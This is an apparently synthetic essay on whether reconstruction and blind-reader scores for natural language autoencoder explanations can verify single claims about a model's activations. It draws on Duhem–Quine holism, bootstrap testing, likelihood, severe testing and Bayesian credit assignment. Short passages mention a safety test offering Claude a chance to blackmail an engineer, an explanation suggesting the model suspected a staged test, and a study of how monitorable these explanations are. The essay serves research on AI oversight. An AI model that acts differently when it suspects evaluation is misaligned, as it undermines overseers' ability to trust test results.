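# Can whole-explanation tests verify individual claims about an AI model's internal states?

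## Explanations of activations and the tests that score them whole

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer of the network then computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, using the lists from the layer below. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. Any information the model has extracted from the text so far, such as the topic, the speaker's mood or a rhyme needed in the next line, can affect the next word only through activations.

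Over the past few years, researchers have built tools that describe an activation in plain English. They call this description, typically a paragraph, an explanation. It consists of claims, which are the smallest parts that can be true or false on their own. Researchers usually test an explanation by giving the entire paragraph one score, which is called a whole-explanation test, or holistic test. But people who use the tools tend to care about one particular claim, such as that the model suspects it is being tested or that it has a hidden goal.

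Nobody can check such a claim by looking at the activation, which is a list of unlabelled decimals. Examining the entries one by one does not help either. Models seem to store more features than the list has entries, so the features overlap and each entry contributes to many of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) summarises this view, known as the superposition hypothesis. There is also no known correct description to compare the claim with. The AI company Anthropic begins its announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) with this problem, that one cannot directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate without knowing what the activation encodes.

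When researchers lack known answers to train on, they can create them. They put an instruction in a prompt, collect activations from the text that follows, and train a second model to answer questions about the instruction. Activation oracles, the subject of *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), learn partly in this way. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the drawback is that researchers can only train on questions they can already answer, and must hope that the skill carries over to the rest.

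### The natural language autoencoder

The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, scores explanations without an answer key. One model turns an activation into text, and a second model reconstructs the activation from that text. The score depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the original. Both models start as copies of the target model, the one whose activations the researchers want to understand.

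The verbalizer turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the numbers the network would normally look up for that token. The verbalizer then generates text as any language model does, producing four or five short passages that total under 500 tokens.

The reconstructor turns an explanation back into an activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one the original activation came from. It processes the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) converts its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. It receives neither the original activation nor the text that the target model was processing, so anything it gets right must come from the explanation or from what it learned in training about activations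 in general.

Training the verbalizer and reconstructor from raw copies fails because the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a word, and it produces nonsense. The researchers therefore start with supervised training. They cut text snippets at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. One snippet, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off mid-name at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary includes the formal style of a chronicle, the move to the next day's events, and the need to finish the word "Joseon". The verbalizer then learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries.

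At this stage, Claude sees only the text, not the activations, and guesses what a model might be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt steers Claude's guesses and introduces unknown biases.

Joint training comes next. For an activation $h$, the verbalizer (AV) produces an explanation $z$, the reconstructor (AR) produces an estimate $AR(z)$, and the loss is the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer might produce for each:

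$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The researchers first scale every activation to length one, so only its direction matters. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, which is why some later papers write the same objective with a cosine.

The reconstructor is trained by plain regression to map each text to a vector closer to the target activation. The verbalizer is harder to train because the loss depends on it only through the words it samples, so it is trained by reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer samples a group of candidate explanations for each activation $h$, each candidate $z$ receives the reward $-\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$, and training makes the better candidates more likely. A Kullback–Leibler penalty, which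 measures how far the verbalizer's word choices have drifted since the supervised stage, keeps the prose readable.

The reward itself does not require explanations to be readable or true. In early runs without the supervised start, some explanations decayed into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Each candidate receives a single reward for its full text, so training reinforces an invented claim in a good candidate as much as the text around it.

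Researchers report the quality of the round trip as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, and the denominator is the error of a baseline that always predicts that average, whatever the explanation. If the baseline has a mean squared error of 0.50 and the NLA has one of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. An FVE of zero means the NLA does no better than the baseline, and one means perfect recovery. The NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised stage, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

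FVE is based on distances between vectors, averaged over a large collection of activations, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the claims are true. A single explanation has only its own squared error, which is one number for a few hundred tokens of text.

A small case shows what that number has to cover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on a passage about Korean historical records and sorted the resulting claims by how specific they were. Put together from the claims they quote, a short explanation of the passage would run:

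1. The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty. (theme)
2. The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong. (named entity)
3. The text refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. (exact detail)

Claim 3 is false because the passage does not name the *Sillok*, though the *Sillok* is a real work, the official annals of the dynasty, and suits the subject. Themes hold up more often than details in these explanations. The reconstructor takes in all three claims as one block of text and returns one vector. The round trip therefore gives a single distance from the original and does not score the dynasty, the king or the book separately. A researcher can delete a claim and run the reconstructor again, but that is a different experiment.

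### Other tests that give one score

Besides rebuilding the activation, researchers can grade an explanation as a unit by questioning a blind reader, a model given only the explanation. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave a reader three kinds of task: classifying the source text in twelve ways (such as by topic, tense, language, or whether a certain name occurs), picking its true continuation from ten candidates, and predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. With explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models, the reader got 79% to 86% of the classifications and 97% to 99% of the continuations right.

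High marks like these can come from the topic alone, so Lek and colleagues added a harder comparison. They paired sources that share nearly all their words but differ in one answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". For each source, they measured how much more probability the reader gave to the right answer with that source's explanation than with the other's. An explanation that covers only the topic, the lending of a book, scores zero.

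Zhao, He and colleagues' *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a similar test for a tool that tries to write out the source text from an activation. A separate model answers two questions from that text alone, one about the gist of the source and one about a detail, and a judge marks the answers against the source. The best version of the tool for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, scored about 0.62 out of 1 on both questions.

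*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses a third format, the lineup. A reader ranks several short accounts of a conversation, one of them true and the others fluent but with one or two claims altered. A language model that read the NLA's explanation covered only 12% of the distance between uninformed guessing and a perfect ranking for one target model, and about 25% for another. The same judge covered 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. Finding the right conversation among unrelated ones was much easier. What a test like this measures therefore depends a good deal on the wrong answers it includes, and a high score with unrelated alternatives is weak evidence that an explanation gets specific details right, such as which king the text mentions.

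Scoring by prediction is older than any of these tools. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write short descriptions of single neurons, each neuron being one unit whose output is a single number. A second model, the simulator, then had to predict from the description alone how strongly the neuron would fire on various pieces of text. The score is the correlation between predicted and real firing, and *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses that definition, on held-out text:

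$$\mathrm{Score}(E) = \mathrm{Corr}\big(\hat{a}(x \mid E),\; a(x)\big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's real firing on input $x$ and $\hat{a}(x \mid E)$ is the simulator's prediction given the description $E$.

Even here, the choice of formula affects which descriptions score well. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron that fires on pets and is tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If the score is the share of firing pictures that a description covers, "animal" and "pet" both score 1. If it is the share of covered pictures on which the neuron fires, "dog" and "pet" both score 1. If it is the overlap divided by all the pictures that either the description covers or the neuron fires on, "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics, and only five, including correlation,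 passed two basic checks against descriptions that are too narrow or too broad.

A neuron description makes a general claim, so the simulator can test it on thousands of inputs, some of which may reveal that part of it is wrong. An NLA explanation lacks this advantage because it describes one activation, at one position in one text, and can be tested only against that vector. Even so, a neuron description such as "fires on pets and on words about the weather" gets a single correlation for both of its claims.

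### Three things that "true" can mean

All this leaves open what it would be for a claim in an explanation to be true. Take claim 2, about Jungjong.

A claim may be true of the input text, as when the passage mentions the person the claim names. This is the only kind of truth that anyone can check directly, by reading the passage. Nearly all published error rates for NLAs measure how often claims fail this check, as judged by a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and found it generally reliable, though it miscategorised some claims. Lek and colleagues require their judge to quote the source whenever it calls a claim supported or contradicted.

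Or the claim may be true of the activation, meaning that the numbers at this position carry information about Jungjong. This can be false even when the passage names him, since an activation two hundred words later may retain nothing about a name in the opening sentence. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and concluded that the specific facts missing from its explanations were largely missing from the activations too.

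An explanation can also be right about an activation when the prompt doesn't support it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and took the activation at the line break. The explanation repeatedly mentioned rabbits. A judge who saw only the prompt would have to mark "rabbit" as unsupported, but the model went on to rhyme with that word, so the explanation was probably right about the activation. The explanation also quoted a header, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt, and the later rhyme does not justify that. Lek and colleagues leave predictions of future text and claims about hidden computation out of their error rates. That is sensible, but it excludes the claims people want these tools for.

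Finally, the claim may be true of what the model uses, meaning that the information about Jungjong affects what the model does next. A model can encode a fact and never act on it. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an explanation with two parts, that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part can be accurate while the second is wrong. An earlier paper on neurons, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tests separately whether a neuron fires on all and only the texts that a description picks out, and whether the neuron has a causal role in how the model handles the concept. GPT-4's descriptions from Bills and colleagues did badly on both tests, including the ones in which GPT-4 had most confidence.

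Researchers cannot inspect what an activation encodes, or what the model uses, as directly as they can inspect a passage of text. They need another instrument to find out what an activation encodes, such as a probe (a simple classifier fitted to read one property from activations), and they have to change something and observe the output to find out what the model uses. Both methods add their own assumptions. Blind readers do not solve this problem, because their answer keys mostly come from the source text. Bauer and colleagues describe the resulting confound, text inversion, for activation oracles. A tool can work out roughly what the text was and answer from that, as any outsider with the text could, without reporting anything about the model's own processing.

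Some of these differences are hard to see because of the vocabulary in this literature. Dingeto calls a claim faithful if it is true of the activation and the reconstruction depends on it, and he expressly excludes the model's later computation. Šekrst and Geld use "faithful" to mean matching the role that the state plays in producing the output. Two papers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on faithfulness without disagreeing about any fact. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, write "plausible" instead of "true" because they can compare a claim with the text but have no ground truth for the model's computation.

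The distinction matters most when there is no text to check an explanation against. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer and did not take it. Its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test, but an NLA explanation contained the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". No transcript can confirm or refute that. The NLA does supply a reconstruction score, which has the advantage of testing the explanation against the activation itself rather than the text. But this score covers the whole explanation, not just that sentence. The question is whether such a score can show which claims in an explanation are true, and in which of the three senses.

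## Duhem, Quine and the testing of claims in bundles

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic account of this problem in physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a set of extracts from his 1906 book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. Duhem considers a physicist who tries to refute a hypothesis by deriving a prediction from it and showing by experiment that the prediction fails. He argues that this is less conclusive than a proof by contradiction in geometry, because the prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with many other assumptions, now usually called auxiliary hypotheses. The error may lie in the hypothesis or in any of these assumptions.

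One of his examples is an experiment on polarised light by Otto Wiener. Franz Neumann had proposed that the vibrations in such light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Wiener calculated that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45° should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating dark and light bands. No bands appeared, so Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But to predict the bands, Wiener had also assumed that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of its vibrations, and that a photographic plate reacts more strongly to more intense light. Henri Poincaré pointed out that one could keep Neumann's hypothesis by assuming that intensity depends on potential energy instead.

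Write H for the hypothesis, A₁ to Aₖ for the auxiliaries and O for the predicted observation. The argument is then:

$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_k) \rightarrow O$$

$$\neg O$$

$$\therefore\; \neg H \lor \neg A_1 \lor \dots \lor \neg A_k$$

If a hypothesis H and its auxiliary assumptions together imply an observation O, and O does not happen, then at least one of those assumptions or H itself is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. A physicist who blames H must already be sure of every auxiliary. Duhem likens the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to work from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

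Duhem did not apply this argument to every science. A physiologist who cuts a nerve root to find out whether a limb still moves can look at the limb. But a physiologist who uses a thermometer or a galvanometer takes the physics behind the instrument on trust. Researchers who study activations always depend on instruments in this way.

In practice, physicists do decide what to blame. Duhem credits this to "good sense", a kind of judgement that logic does not determine. It is not very dependable. When the orbit of Uranus departed from Newton's predictions, astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the predictions, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses these cases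 to argue that good sense does little to solve Duhem's problem.

### Quine's stronger thesis

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) extended the idea from physics to all knowledge, including logic and mathematics. He described our beliefs as a connected fabric that touches experience only at its edges. If you believe there are brick houses on Elm Street but walk down it and see none, you will probably give up that belief. But you could keep it and decide that you were hallucinating.

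Roger Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, separates two claims in this picture. The first is that experience cannot count against a statement on its own, because statements are interconnected. The second is that we can keep any statement, whatever happens, if we change enough of the others. Quine attributed only the first to Duhem, and Ariew argues that Duhem would have rejected both as Quine put them. Duhem held that a failed prediction leaves it unclear what is wrong, but he did not claim that a physicist determined to keep a hypothesis will find a way to do so. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, reads him the same way.

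Quine also treated refutation and confirmation alike when he denied that a single statement can be confirmed or disconfirmed on its own. Duhem's argument supports a version of the claim about disconfirmation, but not the claim about confirmation, because when O does happen, nothing follows about H or any auxiliary. Saying that a successful prediction supports the whole bundle but none of its members requires a theory of support.

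Even when a prediction succeeds, the evidence that fits one theory may fit others equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem contrastive underdetermination. It would remain even if we could solve holist underdetermination, the problem of not knowing which assumption to give up when a prediction fails. Duhem recognized the contrastive problem too. Léon Foucault had found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, and François Arago took such a result to show that light is a wave, since it could not be a stream of particles. Duhem replied that nobody had shown these to be the only options, and that James Clerk Maxwell had since described light as an electrical disturbance.

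Both kinds matter for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evidence about a model often narrows the hypotheses only to an equivalence class, a set that the available experiments cannot distinguish between. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, for example, no analysis of those data can show which one a feature represents. They also note that automatically generated descriptions of features can score well even on random structure.

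### An explanation as a bundle

Take the three-claim explanation from the Korean passage, which mentions the Joseon dynasty, a figure named Jungjong and the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Suppose a researcher predicts that the reconstructor will return a vector close to the original activation. For an explanation with claims c₁ to cₙ, the prediction needs at least these premises:

$$(c_1 \land \dots \land c_n \land R \land K) \rightarrow O$$

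R is the assumption that the reconstructor reads the words in their ordinary sense and converts them into numbers correctly. K is the assumption that the claims cover enough of what the activation encodes. Without K, a poor score would not even show that some claim is false. For example, "The text is in English" may be true and still produce a vector that matches the activation hardly better than the average vector does.

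The three claims plus R and K make five statements, which can be true or false in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A good score rules out none of these, and a poor score rules out only the one in which all five are true. After a poor score, the claim about the *Sillok* is true in 15 of the remaining 31 combinations and false in 16, so a researcher relying on logic alone would have learned almost nothing about it.

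The prediction is about the activation, so the claims have to be true of the activation. We need a further auxiliary assumption to start from what is true of the passage, and another to draw a conclusion about what the model uses.

The argument so far treats the score as pass or fail and uses only deductive logic. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, distinguish a logical form of the problem from an epistemic one, and argue that additional information makes some answers to the epistemic form better than others. Philosophers have proposed several sources of that information. One family of answers assigns probabilities to the hypotheses and updates them, and the next section discusses it.

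### Can one always save a claim?

Adolf Grünbaum argued in 1960 that logic does not guarantee a non-trivial way to rescue a hypothesis. Suppose H and A predict O, but O′ happens instead. To save H, one needs a new auxiliary A′ such that H and A′ together imply O′. The statement "if H, then O′" would work for any H, but it is trivial. One has to find a non-trivial A′, as astronomers found Neptune, and sometimes none exists.

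Ariew points out that this objection applies to Quine's thesis but not to Duhem's, since Duhem never claimed that a rescue always exists. Quine more or less conceded in a letter to Grünbaum, writing that the thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial". Larry Laudan similarly objected that holding on to a belief whatever happens may be psychologically possible without being reasonable. Quine's defenders can reply that our standards of reasonableness are beliefs we might also revise, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this reply seriously. But the reply doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether an explanation is right about Jungjong.

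For explanations, the trivial rescue is a lookup table, which can map any paragraph, however false, to exactly the right activation. A researcher who could choose any reader after the fact could therefore save any claim. Researchers prevent this by training one reconstructor and then using it on new explanations, for which a lookup table has no entry. So it matters a great deal that they fix the reader before they see the score, and that they don't look for a more favourable one when a claim they like scores badly.

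### Testing one part of a theory with another

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), Clark Glymour proposed what he called bootstrap testing. A scientist uses measurements and some parts of a theory to calculate the quantities in a particular hypothesis, then checks whether they fit the hypothesis. The test counts only if other possible measurements, put through the same calculation, would have contradicted the hypothesis.

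The gas law PV = kT is a simple case. It relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a fixed amount of gas, but nobody can measure the constant k directly. If the gas has a pressure of 2 atmospheres, a volume of 3 litres and a temperature of 300 kelvin, the law gives k = 0.02. With that value, the volume of the same gas at 4 atmospheres and 400 kelvin should be 2 litres. If the measured volume is 2.5 litres, the law has failed the test, even though the law was used to calculate k.

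This allows evidence to bear on one hypothesis more than another, but the support is relative to the parts of the theory used in the calculation. If one of those parts is false, its error can cancel an error in the hypothesis under test. Glymour accepted this and took it as a reason to test a hypothesis in several different ways, since the same two errors are unlikely to cancel each time.

A more awkward objection is that the method can count irrelevant evidence as support. David Christensen and other critics raised it in the 1980s, and Glymour tightened his conditions in response. Suppose a theory contains two hypotheses, A = B and B = C, and we can measure A and B but not C. The theory implies A = C, so we may use the measured value of A as the value of C. If A equals B, then B = C appears to pass a test it would have failed had A and B differed, even though we have learned nothing about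 C.

A researcher could easily make this mistake with an explanation that includes both "the scenario is contrived" and "the model suspects a test". If the researcher assumes that a model suspects a test whenever it represents a scenario as contrived, they can count any evidence for the first statement as evidence for the second, which puts the second in the position of C.

Bootstrapping would need at least more than one number. An activation contains many, so in principle a researcher could use the claim about the Joseon dynasty to account for part of the vector and check the claim about the *Sillok* against the rest. A whole-explanation score rules this out because it reduces the comparison to a single distance.

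### What a comparison can favour

In *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, Elliott Sober (2004) argues that holism about evidence is false. He distinguishes a version in which evidence supports or undermines only whole conjunctions of claims from one in which it can support or undermine individual claims but must affect them all alike. In his counterexample, a man called Newman takes a tuberculosis test with a kit from one of two companies, in Madison or Middleton, but we do not know which. Each company has already tried its kit on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to. Sober's table gives the resulting probabilities of a positive result.

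| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Newman tests positive for tuberculosis. With the Madison kit, that result is about 499 times as probable if he has the disease as if he does not. With the Middleton kit, it is 198 times as probable. The result therefore strongly favours the hypothesis that he has tuberculosis, whichever kit was used. It provides almost no evidence about the auxiliary assumption of which kit was used, favouring Madison by a ratio of 1.007 if he is ill and Middleton by 2.5 if he is well.

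I find nothing in Duhem's logic that conflicts with this.

The example works because both companies calibrated their kits on people whose condition they already knew, and Duhem's logic doesn't take that information into account. Galileo similarly tested his telescope on the flags of distant ships and inscriptions on buildings, where he could check the reports independently, before he relied on it for the moons of Jupiter.

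For an explanation, the corresponding table would give the probability of a good score for each combination of two conditions, whether the *Sillok* claim is true and whether the reconstructor takes book titles literally. Researchers can estimate parts of such a table for claims about the input text, because they can read the text. For a claim that the model secretly suspects it is being tested, they have no activations known to contain the suspicion and no equivalent of the ship coming into harbour.

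Sober also points out that comparing two hypotheses doesn't test the assumptions they share. When astronomers compared Newton's theory plus seven planets with Newton's theory plus eight, the orbit of Uranus favoured eight planets. It did not test Newton's theory, because both sides included it. Similarly, if the Korean explanation scores better than a copy that names a different book, that favours one title over the other, given this reader. The comparison doesn't test the claims about the dynasty and Jungjong, or the reader, because these are the same on both sides. The better-scoring title could also be false, since one of two false titles can score better than the other.

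### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, rejects the probabilistic answers to Duhem's problem because, she argues, they describe what a scientist believes without showing where the error lies. She asks instead how good a test was at catching a particular mistake. In her account, a hypothesis passes a severe test when the result fits it and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

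She accepts Duhem's comparison with the doctor but draws the opposite lesson. A doctor can test for strep throat without dissecting the patient or listing every other possible cause of the symptoms. Scientists can likewise break an inquiry into smaller questions. After the solar eclipse of 1919, they first established that starlight passing near the sun was deflected, and by how much. They then argued about whether the cause was the sun's gravity or some other factor that would leave Newton's theory intact.

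We can apply this to a good reconstruction score by asking whether the score would probably have been much worse if a particular claim were false. For the claim about the Joseon dynasty, it plausibly would, since an explanation that described a cookery column instead would presumably produce a quite different reconstruction. There is much less reason to think so for the claim about the *Sillok*, because the title fits the subject so well. The same score can therefore test the theme fairly severely but the detail only weakly.

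Mayo's approach also limits how researchers can excuse a failed prediction. She imagines a researcher who expects a treatment to cause lung cancer, finds no excess of cases, and then searches the data until something seems to explain why, such as a higher vitamin intake among the people exposed. Such a search will often find something even when the treatment is harmless, so the excuse needs its own evidence. Someone defending an explanation can make a similar excuse when a claim does not match the text, by suggesting that it describes the model's thoughts instead. By Mayo's standard, this excuse is acceptable for the rabbit in the carrot couplet, because the later rhyme supports it, but not for the invented header.

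But each smaller test has auxiliary assumptions too. A strep test, for example, depends on the swab and the chemicals working. Mayo answers that scientists can check those separately. This is convincing for swabs, but less so when every available check relies on the same questionable instrument.

### Removable claims and a permanent reader

A researcher can remove a claim from an explanation and still run the test, which is not true of Duhem's auxiliaries. In this respect the researcher is closer to the watchmaker than to the doctor. Wiener's auxiliaries were premises in a derivation, and without his assumption about how photographic plates respond to light, he would have had no prediction about what the plate would show. A claim in an explanation is part of an input, so if the researcher deletes the sentence about the *Sillok*, the reconstructor still returns a vector, which the researcher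 can score as before. An explanation with n claims can yield n + 1 scores, one for the full text and one for each version with a claim missing.

Let $z$ be the full explanation and $z_{-i}$ the same text without claim i. The change in error when the claim is removed is:

$$\Delta_i = \lVert h - AR(z_{-i})\rVert^2 - \lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

A positive value means the claim helped the reconstruction. This is far more specific than one score for the whole paragraph, and Duhem's argument gives no reason to dismiss it. But the reconstructor, AR, appears in both terms, so by Sober's reasoning the comparison presupposes the reconstructor and cannot test it.

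The reconstructor might treat the word "Sillok" merely as a cue for the formal style of a Korean chronicle. Removing the title would then make the reconstruction worse, and $\Delta_i$ would be positive, even though the passage never mentions the book. A reconstructor that treated the title as a statement about a book could produce the same value. Deleting the other claims one after another would not show how the reconstructor had treated the title, because the same reconstructor would read every version.

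A researcher can replace the reconstructor with another reader, an experiment that a later section discusses, but the new reader then joins the bundle in place of the old one. The test always needs some reader, because the distance between a text and an activation can't be measured until something converts one into the other. A blind reader that answers questions about the source has the same role, since its answers depend on how it interprets the words. The reader is therefore a permanent auxiliary, and evidence that it interprets a claim literally has to come from somewhere other than the score it helped to produce.

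## How Bayesian reasoning divides credit and blame among claims

When a prediction fails, logic alone can't identify which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. But researchers trust some assumptions more than others, and they often know which mistakes would affect the result most. Bayesian reasoning lets them express both kinds of knowledge as probabilities and calculate how much the result should change their confidence in each assumption.

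The calculation starts from a prior, the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing the result. It ends with a posterior, the probability they should give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. For a claim C and a test that an explanation either passes or fails:

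$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{pass})}{P(\neg C \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid C)}{P(\text{pass} \mid \neg C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}$$

The first ratio on the right is the Bayes factor for a pass. If a pass is ten times as probable when C is true as when C is false, it multiplies the odds on C by ten. If a pass is equally probable either way, the odds don't change. Sober's ratio of 499 for the Madison tuberculosis kit was a Bayes factor.

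An explanation contains other claims too, and they may affect whether it passes. The numerator is therefore an average over them:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid C) = \sum_{s} P(\text{pass} \mid C, s)\,P(s \mid C)$$

Here *s* ranges over every combination of truth values for the other claims. The denominator is the same average with C false. So two people can fully agree on how a test behaves and still calculate different Bayes factors for C, because they assign different probabilities to the other claims.

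### Two claims and one score

The Korean explanation claims (A) that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty and (B) that it refers to the *Sillok*. A claim counts as true if it is true of the activation, and an explanation passes if its reconstruction error falls below a threshold. Suppose a researcher gives A a prior of 0.8 and B 0.4, and treats them as independent, so that learning about one would not change the probability of the other. The researcher expects a pass 90% of the time if both claims are true, 85% if only A is true, and 10% if A is false. These numbers are invented but plausible for a reader that depends mostly on the topic.

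| | Prior | Chance of a pass | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.288 |
| Only A true | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.408 |
| Only B true | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| Neither true | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.012 |

The last column adds up to 0.716, the overall probability of a pass. After a pass, the probability of A is the share of that total in the two rows where A is true, which is 0.696/0.716, or 0.97. The same calculation for B gives 0.296/0.716, or 0.41. The probability that both are true rises from 0.32 to 0.40.

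A pass therefore nearly settles whether the claim about the dynasty (A) is true, but barely changes the probability of the claim about the book (B). The chance of a pass is 0.87 if A is true (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.85) and 0.10 if A is false, so the Bayes factor is 8.7. For B, the chances are 0.74 and 0.70, so the Bayes factor is 1.06. Even if we were certain of A, the Bayes factor for B would still be about 1.06 (0.9/0.85).

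A failed test lowers the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.37 and that of B from 0.4 to 0.37. The claims end up equally probable, but A gets more of the blame, because the failure cuts the odds on A to about a seventh of their previous value and the odds on B by only 13%.

Running the same reconstructor on the same explanation again adds no evidence for B, because it gives the same score. Further passes would need to come from tests that go wrong independently of one another, and these are hard to find for a single activation. If the researcher had such tests and already knew that A was true, each pass would multiply the odds on B by 1.06. Raising the probability of B from 0.4 to 0.9 would then take 46 passes without a single fail.

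### Adding doubt about the reader

So far the researcher has trusted the reconstructor. Now add a third hypothesis, R, that it takes words in their ordinary sense, with a prior of 0.7 and independent of the claims. If R is true, the chances of a pass are as before. If R is false, suppose the explanation passes 60% of the time whatever the truth of its claims. The calculation now has eight rows instead of four, and gives these results:

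| | Before | Pass, reader trusted | Pass, reader in doubt | Fail, reader trusted | Fail, reader in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dynasty) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| B (*Sillok*) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| A and B | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| R (literal reader) | 0.70 | – | 0.74 | – | 0.62 |

Doubt about the reader weakens the evidence from both a pass and a fail. The Bayes factor for A after a pass drops from 8.7 to 3.2. After a fail, A still has a probability of 0.53 because part of the blame now falls on the reader. The results for B hardly change, since the score already provided little evidence about it.

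The pass also slightly raises the probability that the reader is literal, but only because a literal reader in this example is somewhat more likely to produce a pass than a non-literal one (0.716 against 0.6). If a non-literal reader would produce a pass 95% of the time, perhaps because it and the verbalizer had developed private conventions during training, a pass would instead lower the probability that the reader is literal from 0.70 to 0.64.

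### Newton, the tides and the choice of numbers

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling applied this kind of calculation to Duhem's problem, using a case from astronomy. Astronomers had noticed that the Moon seemed to be speeding up very slowly. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted the effect, and astronomers took this as a triumph for the theory. John Couch Adams later found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and the corrected prediction no longer matched the observations. Astronomers treated the mismatch as a minor embarrassment. They kept Newton's theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and other influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

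Dorling (1982) argues in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* that this was rational, though it looks dogmatic. He gives Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary a prior of 0.6. If the auxiliary is false, an unknown disturbance is at work, and he puts the chance of the observed acceleration at 1/20, whether Newton is right or wrong. If both hypotheses are true, the chance is zero. If the auxiliary is true but Newton's theory is false, some rival theory is correct. Dorling estimates that about 1 in 50 of the rivals, weighted by how plausible astronomers found them, would produce an effect of roughly the right size, and that such a theory would have a 1/20 chance of matching the observed figure.

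With these numbers, the failed prediction lowers Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.897 and the auxiliary from 0.6 to 0.003.

The higher prior of Newton's theory matters less to its survival than Dorling himself first thought. If the priors are swapped, to 0.6 for Newton's theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, Newton's theory falls only to 0.56 and the auxiliary still falls to 0.067. The 1/20 cancels out. The 1 in 50 is what protects Newton's theory, since almost none of its rivals could explain the Moon's acceleration without some disturbance either. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. Most rival theories could easily accommodate rising living standards, so the failure counted heavily against Marx's theory.

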